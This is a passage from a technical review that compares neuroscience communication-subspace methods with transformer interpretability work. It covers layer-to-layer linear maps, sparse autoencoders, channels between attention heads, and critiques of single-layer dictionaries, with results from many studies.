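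They then compared the quarter of trials with the largest difference to the quarter with the smallest. Some PM neurons responded more strongly when the projecting neurons were relatively active, and others responded more weakly. Fewer neurons changed in a third visual area, as expected if the effect came from the direct projection to PM.

Vasile and colleagues also used light to activate the projecting fibres. With both methods, among neurons that became more active, signals from V1 mostly added a constant amount to PM's responses, while signals from PM mostly multiplied V1's responses. On average, activating the fibres from PM made the differences between these V1 neurons' responses to different gratings about 1.4 times as large. A multiplicative effect is hard to represent with one linear model for all stimuli, because the same feedback signal adds more to a strong response than to a weak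 one.

Activating a whole pathway still doesn't show which patterns of activity the target responds to. To study this, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, used shaped light to activate chosen groups of 3 to 20 neurons in LM. They then trained a classifier to identify which group they had activated from activity outside LM. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

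In another experiment, they activated V1 neurons that prefer the same grating orientation. A classifier trained on the responses of neurons outside V1 to real gratings picked the matching orientation in 27% of trials, against 25% by chance. The effect is tiny. The experiment also did not test a communication subspace, because they chose the neurons by orientation preference rather than by regression. The same equipment could be used for that test, by activating a pattern that regression classifies as predictive and comparing its effect with that of a private pattern.

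### What nonlinear models add

More flexible models can find relations that linear regression misses. Jha, Song and Shanechi (2026), in *Prioritized nonlinear modeling of shared dynamics across neural populations*, built one that keeps a small running summary of the source area's past activity:

xₖ₊₁ = A(xₖ) + K(aₖ)

bₖ = C(xₖ) + noise

Here aₖ and bₖ are the source and target activity at time step k, and xₖ is the summary. Training adjusts the functions A, K and C to minimize the squared error in predicting the target. Each function can be linear or a small neural network, so researchers can see where a nonlinear function improves the prediction.

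Jha and colleagues tested the model on the sensory and motor cortex of one monkey and on two parts of the hippocampus, CA1 and CA3, in one rat. It predicted the target better than a fully linear version did for all eight pairings of source and target, including those within a single area. Between areas, making only C nonlinear was largely enough. This result does not necessarily show where the nonlinearity arises in the brain.

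The model also outperformed a nonlinear model of the same form whose summary was learned from the source's own activity. Flexibility alone did not make up for training on the wrong target, a result directly relevant to single-layer dictionaries.

To allow for activity that the target generates itself, Jha and colleagues measured how much the source improved a prediction that already used the target's own past:

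partial R² = (E_B − E_AB) / E_B

E_B is the squared error when only the target's past is available, and E_AB is the error when the source's past is available too. By this measure, motor cortex contributed more to predicting sensory cortex than the reverse, and CA3 contributed slightly more to predicting CA1, which fits the known anatomy. But Jha and colleagues warn that a shared input arriving at different times could produce such results, and that only perturbing the activity could determine whether it did.

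A model that predicts natural activity well may still predict the effects of an intervention poorly. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) compares a linear and a nonlinear model of one monkey's prefrontal cortex, using 686 ordinary trials and 685 with electrical stimulation. The nonlinear model was clearly better at forecasting activity on the trials with stimulation, but not on the ordinary ones.

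In any network, researchers can use prediction to find a possible channel between two areas, but they need to intervene to test it. After fitting a predictor to natural activity, they can change the source along a predictive dimension and, separately, by a similar amount along a private one. If the predictor has found a real channel, the target should respond much more to the change along the predictive dimension. Language models need this test too, since any two layers share input from earlier layers, but there researchers can set activations to exact values and rerun the rest of the model.

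## How much of a transformer layer can be predicted from an earlier one?

A linear map can predict most of a transformer layer from the layer before it, largely because each layer receives a copy of the previous residual stream and adds to it. V2 doesn't start from a copy of V1, so the neuroscientists' regression can mislead researchers who apply it to a language model. A brain area's responses are also noisy, varying slightly each time an animal sees the same picture, while a transformer produces the same activations every time it processes the same text. Researchers also know a transformer's weights exactly, so they can work out which directions can affect each part of the network.

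### The copied stream and the shared text

Suppose the residual stream has a total variance of 100, and the next layer adds an update with a variance of 4 that is uncorrelated with the stream. The new stream has a variance of 104. If we predict the new stream by copying the old one, the only error is the update, so the R-squared is 1 − 4/104, or 96%. But a linear prediction of the update from the old stream has an R-squared of 0, so the 96% comes entirely from copying and not from predicting what the layer added.

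*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports the best linear map from each layer to the next in several families of open models, including LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. The maps scored about 0.99 on a measure equivalent to R-squared. The scores fell considerably when the maps had to predict only what each layer added to the residual stream. Each layer's update is small compared with the stream, so the original scores mostly reflected the copying of the stream from one layer to the next.

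Shared input is a confound here too. Subtracting the average response to each input, as Semedo did, would leave nothing to analyse in a transformer, because its response to a given text is always the same. Layers covary only because texts differ, and the text drives every layer. Suppose layer 5 encodes that a passage is in French, and layers 10 and 20 each read this and add something. What layer 10 adds will predict what layer 20 adds, even if layer 20 reads nothing that layer 10 wrote.

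Researchers can record every activation in a transformer, so they can measure any common input. They could control for layer 5's output, for example, by adding it to the regression. But with thousands of overlapping features, it is hard to know what else to add, so intervention is still the more direct check.

### Predicting what a layer adds

An MLP block's output is a fixed function of its input at the same position, so if a linear map fails to predict the output even with plenty of data, the reason is nonlinearity. A low R-squared is therefore easier to interpret here than the 15% that Semedo found for V2, where random firing and unrecorded neurons limited the prediction.

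In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted linear maps to the MLP blocks of three small models with 12 layers each. In GPT-2, the best map accounted for 99.6% of the variance of the third layer's MLP output but only 22% of the ninth's. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and type of nonlinearity as GPT-2, yet the best map for its second layer accounted for 45% of the variance, compared with 95% in GPT-2. So how linear a block is depends on what the model learned as well as on its design. Each model's pattern across layers stayed much the same when Whipp switched from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

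Whipp also used reduced-rank regression to count the dimensions needed for 90% of the full R-squared. GPT-2's third layer needed only one, because a single direction with enormous variance accounted for nearly all of the overall fit. Transformers are known to have a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest, and these can dominate the regression. The median R-squared for a single output coordinate was only 0.16, so the result may not indicate a narrower communication subspace than the one between V1 and V2. In contrast, the first layer of Pythia-160m needed 376 dimensions, with an overall R-squared of 0.92 and a median R-squared of 0.89 across coordinates.

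The small part of a layer's output that a linear regression misses can matter a great deal to later layers. Whipp replaced individual MLP blocks with their linear approximations and measured perplexity, the model's uncertainty about the next token expressed as a number of equally likely options. In llama-160m, the linear map for the first layer had an R-squared of 0.96, but substituting it for the block raised perplexity by 76, from about 41. The map for GPT-2's first layer fitted worse, with an R-squared of 0.79, but raised perplexity by only 2.6.

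Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, predicted the update of a whole layer, attention and MLP together. In Mistral 7B, R-squared rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 at every depth, which is hard to reconcile with Whipp's low values for the middle layers. Salfati's formula doesn't subtract the average update, so it counts a constant update as predicted, which may explain part of the difference.

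Salfati also tested whether the stream's largest fluctuations are the ones that matter, as Semedo had done for V1. Partway through GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions accounted for 90% of the stream's variance. Keeping only the eight largest dimensions in the middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

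In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance dimensions of one middle layer with the 128 that canonical correlation analysis picked for predicting the last layer. The two sets overlapped by 4%, about as much as random subspaces of that size would (128 of 4,096 dimensions is 3%). Some mismatch was likely anyway, because canonical correlation analysis ignores variance. The perplexity results are stronger evidence because they come from changing the model's activations.

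Variance is a poor guide to importance in GPT-2, as in V1. The evidence for private dimensions is weaker. When Salfati added a little noise along each of GPT-2's 768 principal directions in turn, the model's predictions changed by a similar average amount for each direction. However, a direction that the next layer ignores could still affect the output, because the residual stream carries it to later layers.

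### Wide channels across several layers

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted maps over longer distances in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each map predicts the stream k layers later, at the same token:

v̂ₗ₊ₖ = Tᵣvₗ + b

Here vₗ is the activation at layer l, b is a constant vector, and Tᵣ is a matrix of rank r, so the prediction can use at most r dimensions of the earlier stream. Szablewski and Masiak fitted the maps with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They collected activations on 250,000 tokens for fitting and testing. The target was the entire later stream, including the part copied from the earlier stream.

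They used published sparse autoencoders to see which features a map could predict. They projected the later layer's real and predicted activations onto a latent's decoder direction, then computed R-squared over the tokens where that latent was active. A high value suggests that the feature was already present in the earlier layer and passed through linearly. They took a low value as a sign that the layers in between had built it.

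When the target was layer 10, many features had an R-squared above 0.95 for leaps of one or four layers, but longer leaps preserved fewer. When the target was layer 20, fewer features passed through linearly, even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have spare room in the residual stream, while later ones overwrite old information. This is still a guess, because they tested only two target layers in one model. The test also covers only the roughly 5% of latents they selected as high quality, and it can't find features that the single-layer dictionary missed.

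To measure the width of the channel, they used canonical correlation analysis to pair directions in the later stream with directions in the earlier one. Let ρ₁ be the correlation of the best pair, ρ₂ that of the next, and so on. If one rescales the later stream to have the same variance in every direction, the highest R-squared that any linear map of rank r can reach is

R²_ceiling(r) = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / 2,304

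Transport efficiency is the fitted map's R-squared on the rescaled stream, divided by this ceiling. An efficiency of 1 means that no linear map of the same rank could do better.

For adjacent layers, efficiency rose almost in proportion to the rank and came close to 1 only near full rank. For predictions 7 and 10 layers ahead, it levelled off earlier and at lower values. The steady rise for adjacent layers may be partly due to how Szablewski and Masiak limited the rank. They dropped the directions with the smallest weights in the matrix, whereas reduced-rank regression chooses directions by how much they contribute to the prediction. A map between adjacent layers is close to a copy, which weights all directions about equally, so dropping those with the smallest weights is a nearly arbitrary choice.

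They estimated the number of dimensions in the channel with a separate formula:

d_eff = (Σρᵢ²)² / Σ(ρᵢ²)²

If m of the squared correlations are equal and the rest are zero, d_eff is m. The estimated d_eff was 2,198 (95% of the residual stream's dimensions) for predictions one layer ahead, 1,453 (63%) for seven layers ahead and 1,291 (56%) for ten.

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than the 2.2 dimensions between V1 and V2, but they don't show that transformer layers communicate more richly than brain areas. The residual stream is copied from layer to layer, so many dimensions would be predictable even if the later layers used none of them. Semedo's recordings also had at most 37 V2 neurons, which capped the number of dimensions, and Semedo counted only dimensions that detectably improved a noisy prediction.

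The effective dimension (d_eff) depends on how evenly the correlations are spread, not on how strong they are. If every squared correlation were 0.01, d_eff would be 2,304, even though the earlier layer would explain only 1% of the rescaled later one. Random-matrix theory implies that even two unrelated data sets of this width would give about 1,150 because of chance correlations in a finite sample. The estimate of 1,291 for ten layers is not far above that, so it is not very informative without evidence that the prediction is good.

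The perplexity test supplies some of that evidence. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the later activation with the predicted one at 5 of 256 positions and compared the damage with that from replacing it with zeros. The map did under 1.2% as much damage for leaps of fewer than five layers and 7.1% as much for ten layers. When they replaced the activations at every position, the figure for ten layers was at most 13.5%. When they gave the map a vector of zeros, it returned only the constant b, which did about as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. The maps therefore preserve information about the particular token.

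This intervention tests how good the prediction is, not whether the model uses a particular channel. Nobody changed the earlier layer along a predictive direction to see how the later layer responded. Szablewski and Masiak also didn't compare their maps with copying the earlier activation forward unchanged, which might have worked nearly as well for layers close together.

Szablewski and Masiak's maps use only the activation at the same token, so they miss information that attention brings in from other tokens. If an attention head copied a feature from another position, such as France in "The capital of France is", that feature would get a low R-squared and look newly computed. They acknowledge this limitation and propose maps between different tokens as future work.

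### Training a dictionary on the remainder

If copying accounts for most of a layer, a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer will spend most of its latents on information that was already there. In the example with variances of 100 and 4, a dictionary trained on the new stream could ignore the layer's update completely and still reconstruct 96% of the variance. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to avoid this by subtracting what an earlier layer predicts and training the dictionary on the remainder:

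r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

They fitted the matrix A and the constant c by ridge regression before training the dictionary. To reconstruct the later layer, they applied the same linear map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and added the dictionary's output. This is the opposite of searching for a communication subspace, because the method discards the predictable part of the later layer and keeps the rest.

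Poduval and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, spaced six layers apart, and compared them with ordinary dictionaries. The new dictionaries explained 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82–90% for the ordinary ones. Yet when reconstructions replaced the activations in all four layers, the model predicted text better with the new dictionaries, provided that each dictionary received activations from an unmodified run. At the largest setting, 320 active latents per layer, the model's loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

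In practice, a replacement in one layer changes the input to the next dictionary. Under this harder condition, ordinary dictionaries worked better on Pythia with 40 or 80 active latents per layer, while the new ones worked better with 160 or 320. On Gemma-2-9B, Poduval and colleagues tested only 160 active latents per layer. At every spacing of layers, the new dictionaries increased the loss by roughly half as much as ordinary ones (0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37).

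The comparison is slightly uneven, because reconstructing a later layer uses latents from all the earlier dictionaries in the chain. Up to four times as many active latents can contribute at the fourth layer. The new dictionaries still reconstructed less variance, so the extra latents don't fully explain the results, but they may account for some of the improvement in the loss.

Results for individual latents were mixed. On Gemma, classifiers that used the five most informative latents to identify properties such as a text's topic or language were 90.1% accurate with the new dictionaries and 86.5% accurate with ordinary ones. Another test checked whether switching off a few latents could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession, without harming the classification. On Pythia, ordinary dictionaries had the better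 average on this test in all eight settings.

Poduval and colleagues argue that their method directs latents towards what the next layer uses. The experiments support this only indirectly, since the training target is based on an earlier layer and contains no information about later ones. The remainder is new in the sense that a linear map couldn't predict it from the earlier layer at the same position. It may contain information that attention has just moved to that position, or activity that no later layer uses. The predictable part, which is discarded, may contain an older feature that the next layer uses, and that feature would have to be found in an earlier layer's dictionary.

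### Narrow channels between attention heads

The channels between attention heads are much narrower than those between whole layers. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, but each head compresses what it reads into queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Leaving aside layer normalisation, a head can therefore depend on at most 3 × 64 = 192 dimensions of the stream. The other 576 are private with respect to that head, meaning it cannot read them, and we can find them from the weights alone. But a layer has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so the layer as a whole may have no private dimensions.

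Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that some pairs of heads use only one or two dimensions. They studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a "mover" head that copies a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads that stop it from attending to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues to look for the channel between them:

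score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix the first head writes with, W₂ is the matrix the second head reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the first head writes in the same directions that the second reads. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to be useful, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score above random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. After the split, a single part stood out in the inhibition heads. In one of these heads, that part's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the head's parts.

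They tested these channels by intervention. Deleting the highest-scoring part from an inhibition head's weights generally weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect on its own. They also replaced a head's output with a vector along the channel. Varying the vector's size switched the mover head's attention between the first and second name, whichever names the sentence contained, so the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Directions outside the channel did not have this effect. Of the work on transformer channels described here, this comes closest to the test of comparing a predictive direction with a private one.

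The same channels matter when the model must name the one item missing from a repeated list. Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86% by setting three inhibition heads to the values that pointed to the correct item. Choosing those values required knowing the answer, so the result shows that later heads read the channel, but not that the model can use it this well unaided. The researchers also started from heads whose roles were already known, and found no narrow channel for the one connection they examined that goes through a head's keys.

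### Finding the signals behind one attention decision

Weights show which channels exist but not which ones a model uses on a particular text. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) combined the weights with activations from a single run. According to their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the goal is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that an attention head would not have attended to a token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

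The calculation begins with the head's score for attending from token d to token s, before the scores are turned into weights:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the activations at the two tokens, uₖ and vₖ are paired directions that the head reads, and σₖ is the strength of the kth pair. Each activation is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so every term splits further into contributions from each one. A few of these contributions usually account for most of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this kind of decomposition to trace paths between GPT-2's heads.

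Franco and Crovella's method chose components and directions separately, and replaced the nonlinear step that turns scores into weights with a linear one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved on both points. Each candidate is one component writing along one direction, and the method removes the most important candidates until the real attention weight falls below a threshold. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, this reduced the average number of connections in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 to 215, and most of the remaining signals used one direction.

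Franco and colleagues also removed some of these signals while the model ran. This often changed its performance on the naming task, even though the stream before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that similarity, the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one makes up only about 2% of its squared length. A dictionary trained on squared error could therefore miss such a signal with almost no increase in its error. The experiments confirm that small parts of the stream can affect behaviour, but they don't show that real dictionaries miss these signals.

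The method covers only why heads attend where they do and leaves out what MLP blocks compute from their inputs. Many signals are also hard to describe. Using an automated test, Franco and colleagues found better-than-chance descriptions for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### A map of every possible connection

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applied the composition score to every possible connection in seven models, including those between individual neurons. The baseline for every pair is a squared score of 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, because that is exactly the average when the writer and reader have randomly oriented directions. Across the seven models, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from this baseline, compared with about 5% in untrained models. Some pairs were strongly aligned, while others were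 closer to perpendicular than expected by chance.

Training seems to increase alignment in other kinds of network too. *Communication subspaces align with training in ANNs* describes a similar comparison in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Activations became more aligned with the weights that take them as input, though less so in deeper layers. The study reports no intervention.

In GPT-2, the median distance between strongly connected heads was five layers. A regression from one layer to the next would miss many of these connections. A signal would seem not to be shared with later layers until it reached the head that uses it, much like preparatory activity in motor cortex before a movement.

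Wang grouped GPT-2's 144 heads by the strength of their connections. One group of 30 contained all five known induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Wang froze the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values and measured how much better the model still predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. This improvement fell by 94.7%, while freezing random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers, reduced it by a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%, so other heads in the group also contribute.

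The map also ranked a head known to pass on the previous token as the strongest writer to the keys of every induction head. Merullo and colleagues had found no narrow channel for this type of connection, so it may be spread over more than one or two dimensions.

Wang then looked for directions that many heads share and that mainly carry position. Deleting two such directions from the stream throughout the model removed 82–96% of the benefit from repetition in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But deleting the shared directions also raised the loss on ordinary text. In the three Pythia models it rose by 8 to 10 nats, which leaves a model about as bad as one that guesses at random among its roughly 50,000 tokens. In the GPT-2 models it rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, and even 1.3 nats multiplies perplexity by almost four. These directions are clearly important to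 the models, but the experiment doesn't show that they form a channel specifically for copying.

Wang tested only in-context copying, so the functions of the other groups remain unknown. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but two strongly connected heads may pass no information between them on a given text.

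## Why might a dictionary trained on one layer find the wrong features?

A dictionary trained on one layer can reproduce that layer's activity accurately but split it into different features from the ones later layers use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that sparse autoencoders may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computations. In 2025 other interpretability researchers made this argument more general by distinguishing features of the activations, which give the shortest description of a layer's activity, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of how the model computes its output. They think training on a single layer is likely to produce features of the activations, because it rewards only a good description of that layer's activity.

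### How the two kinds of features can differ

Activations contain patterns from the data that the model never uses. Suppose a small network computes some function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, the points (x, y) all lie on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this relationship. The curve still shows up in the activations, because the network calculates them from x and y. A dictionary trained on these activations would probably have latents for different stretches of the curve, even though the network's computation doesn't depend on it. Text contains far more such regularities than a model of limited size could use, so explaining all of a layer's activity might be harder than explaining the model.

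Even when the model uses a curve, the dictionary may divide it in the wrong places. Suppose the activations follow a curve through ten dimensions, and later layers read it through 100 directions, most of them concentrated along a few important stretches. A dictionary of 500 latents trained on squared error would divide the curve according to where the activations fall, because the activations don't show which stretches are important. Few of its latents would match the model's 100 directions.

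Real dictionaries do split curved representations into pieces. Shi and colleagues describe tests by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B in which many latents together covered a single curve, each responding to one part of it. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. The tests don't show whether the model itself divides up years this way.

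Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of features over latents for the separate features the model uses. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that matched the model would have four latents, for blue, red, square and circle, with two active for each object. A dictionary with one latent for each combination would also have four latents, but only one would be active for each object. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a sparsity requirement favours the combinations.

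The older penalty, which adds up the sizes of the active entries, gives the same result. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, reconstructing a blue square takes two entries of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent of the same length, pointing halfway between them, takes one entry of √2, about 1.41.

Whether sparsity favours single features or pairs of features can depend on how many features are active. Suppose two independent groups each contain n features, with k active in each group at a time. A dictionary of single features has 2n latents, of which 2k are active. A dictionary of pairs has n² latents, of which k² are active, because each active feature in one group forms a pair with each active feature in the other. At k = 1, one pair is active compared with two single features, so sparsity favours pairs. At k = 2, both dictionaries have four active latents.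 At k = 3, nine pairs are active compared with six single features, so sparsity favours single features. These counts don't depend on which directions later layers use, so if those layers used a separate direction for each pair, the sparser dictionary would have the right features at k = 1 and the wrong ones at k = 3.

This count assumes that a pair's latent is active whenever both its features are present. At k = 3, three well-chosen pairs would be enough to reconstruct the activation by including each of the six features once. But when the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the natural encoder for pairs gives all nine pairs the same score, so it can't reliably select three that include every feature.

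Something similar happens when one feature implies another. Every occurrence of the word "short" begins with S, so a dictionary with latents for "short" and "begins with S" would normally activate both on that word. It can activate only the "short" latent if that latent also includes the "begins with S" direction. Shi and colleagues describe a simple case where this leaves the reconstruction unchanged and reduces the penalty, even though the two features are perpendicular.

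In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that generally responded to words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", while another latent responded to that word. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. Anyone who relied on the general latent to detect words beginning with S would have missed "short".

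Finally, a network may need several neurons to compute one quantity, and their activity then contains by-products of the calculation. Suppose an MLP block approximates x², for x between 0 and 3, with three neurons:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1. The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2), which gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) reconstructs every activation perfectly, but none of these directions is the one the next layer reads. The latents would even look meaningful, because they become active when x passes 0, 1 and 2.

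As in the earlier two-neuron example, the important direction stands out only when one looks at the target. With a single output, anyone could read that direction from the weights. But a real block might have 40,000 neurons and compute 80,000 functions, each using about ten neurons. The functions would then have to share neurons, which would make it much harder to separate the directions that matter from the by-products.

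### Can interventions or later layers solve the problem?

Some researchers accept these examples but still consider a single layer a good place to start, because it contains all the information the model needs for its prediction. Critics of single-layer dictionaries reply that the raw neurons contain the same information, without any reconstruction error. Researchers train a dictionary to divide that information into the right pieces, and it can fail to do so even when the layer contains all the information.

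Another defence is that researchers can test latents after training by switching a latent off (ablation) or adding its direction to the activations (steering), then checking whether the output changes as the latent's description suggests. The critics answer that researchers often don't know exactly how the output should change. A latent that points only roughly in the right direction will have roughly the right effect. In the example with x and y, switching off the latent for one stretch of the curve would change x and y, and so the output, even though the network doesn't use the curve. Interventions can therefore show that a direction affects the output without showing that the dictionary divides the activity as the model does.

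Others doubt that the mismatch matters much. Someone who finds latents for red squares and red circles has still learned that the model represents colour and shape, and can combine the two latents' effects on later layers to find the effect of "red". Critics of single-layer dictionaries reply that this uses information about later layers, which is what they recommend. They also concede that their examples don't prove single-layer dictionaries are useless. A different level of description is probably good enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor that only has to detect when a conversation turns to weapons doesn't need the model's own units, as long as its latents don't have gaps like the one for "short".

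A dictionary trained to predict a later layer can still find the wrong features. Suppose a block rotates the plane that contains x and y. A dictionary trained to predict the rotated points could use one latent for each stretch of the curve and map it to its rotated position, even though the rotation does not depend on the curve. The critics acknowledge that transcoders and crosscoders, which use more than one layer, can fail in this way. Transcoders and crosscoders can also learn pairs of features instead of single features, because pairs may be sparser in every layer.

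Training on the model's final output should help with unused structure, since a pattern that no later layer uses can't affect the output. Braun and colleagues tried this partway through GPT-2 small. They replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and trained the dictionary to preserve the model's next-token probabilities. They dropped the usual squared error but kept a sparsity penalty.

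To preserve the model's predictions equally well, an ordinary dictionary needed 69 active latents per token on average, while the new one needed only 28. So the ordinary dictionary must have used many latents to represent activity that had little effect on the output. This is the most direct evidence here that training on one layer favors the wrong features, though Braun and colleagues tested only small models.

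With the new dictionary, the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different route. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version to reproduce those activations as well. It needed 37 active latents and stayed much closer to the original activations in later layers. Neither version removes the preference for pairs, because a dictionary of pairs can preserve the output just as well as one of single features.

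### Dictionaries trained on random networks

If many latents reflect patterns in text, dictionaries should find interpretable latents even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained dictionaries on both the original and randomized models.

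Heap and colleagues then had a language model describe each latent, based on text that activated it. The language model also used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. These judgments were scored by AUROC, where 50% is guessing. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in smaller models. Scores were near 50% in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the same word no longer produced the same input.

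A random network can produce interpretable latents because it passes on sparse structure from its input. Suppose the input is Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The features are the same and just as sparse, but they now have different directions, which a dictionary can learn. A real network's nonlinear steps complicate this. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks preserve sparse structure and may increase it, but they didn't establish which effect explains the transformer results.

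However, the latents from trained networks were more sophisticated. They responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. The dictionaries had apparently picked up something the trained models had learned that the interpretability scores didn't measure, so Heap and colleagues criticise the scores rather than claim that dictionaries recover nothing from training.

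Chess allows a clearer comparison because researchers know which facts about the board to look for. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the board from dictionary latents. The best dictionaries for a trained chess model scored 0.85, while those for a model with random weights scored 0.01. Linear classifiers trained directly on the chess model's activations scored 0.98. So dictionaries can recover things a model has learned, but these dictionaries missed some information that linear classifiers could extract from the same layer.

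In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the dictionary. They started each latent in a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above during training. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the restricted dictionary scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, its accuracy was 0.69 with the restricted dictionary and 0.72 with the ordinary one.

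The restricted dictionary even did well on interventions, scoring 0.73 against the ordinary dictionary's 0.72. The test was to change one fact about a subject without changing others, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. A good score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the right ones.

The restriction still left latents room to move toward real features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent could keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with the feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the intervention score fell to about 0.6. Shi and colleagues also cite a more specific test, in which fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on the task of completing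 sentences such as the one about John and Mary.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data, where they knew the correct features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some much more common than others. All four types of dictionary accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The TopK type recovered 43%. The experiment had no later layer whose features could differ from those in the data, so these failures came from the training method. A dictionary can therefore find the wrong features even when the activations consist of exactly the kind it is supposed to find.

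### What the reconstructions leave out

The reconstruction error is the activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction of it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The activation fully determines the error, though not necessarily in a simple way. A linear map from the activation accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates. Another linear map from the activation accounted for 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

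Dictionaries seem to consistently miss parts of the activation space. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Dictionaries trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for dictionaries trained on the predictable part.

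The model uses at least some of the activity that the dictionary misses. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Some of the error may still be structure in the data that the model doesn't use.

The usual figures can badly understate how much is missing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that accounted for 99.96% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. But about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, because of the few coordinates that vary far more than the rest. In all the other directions together, the dictionaries left 33% of the variance unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

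unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For Qwen, the share elsewhere was about 890 times the total.

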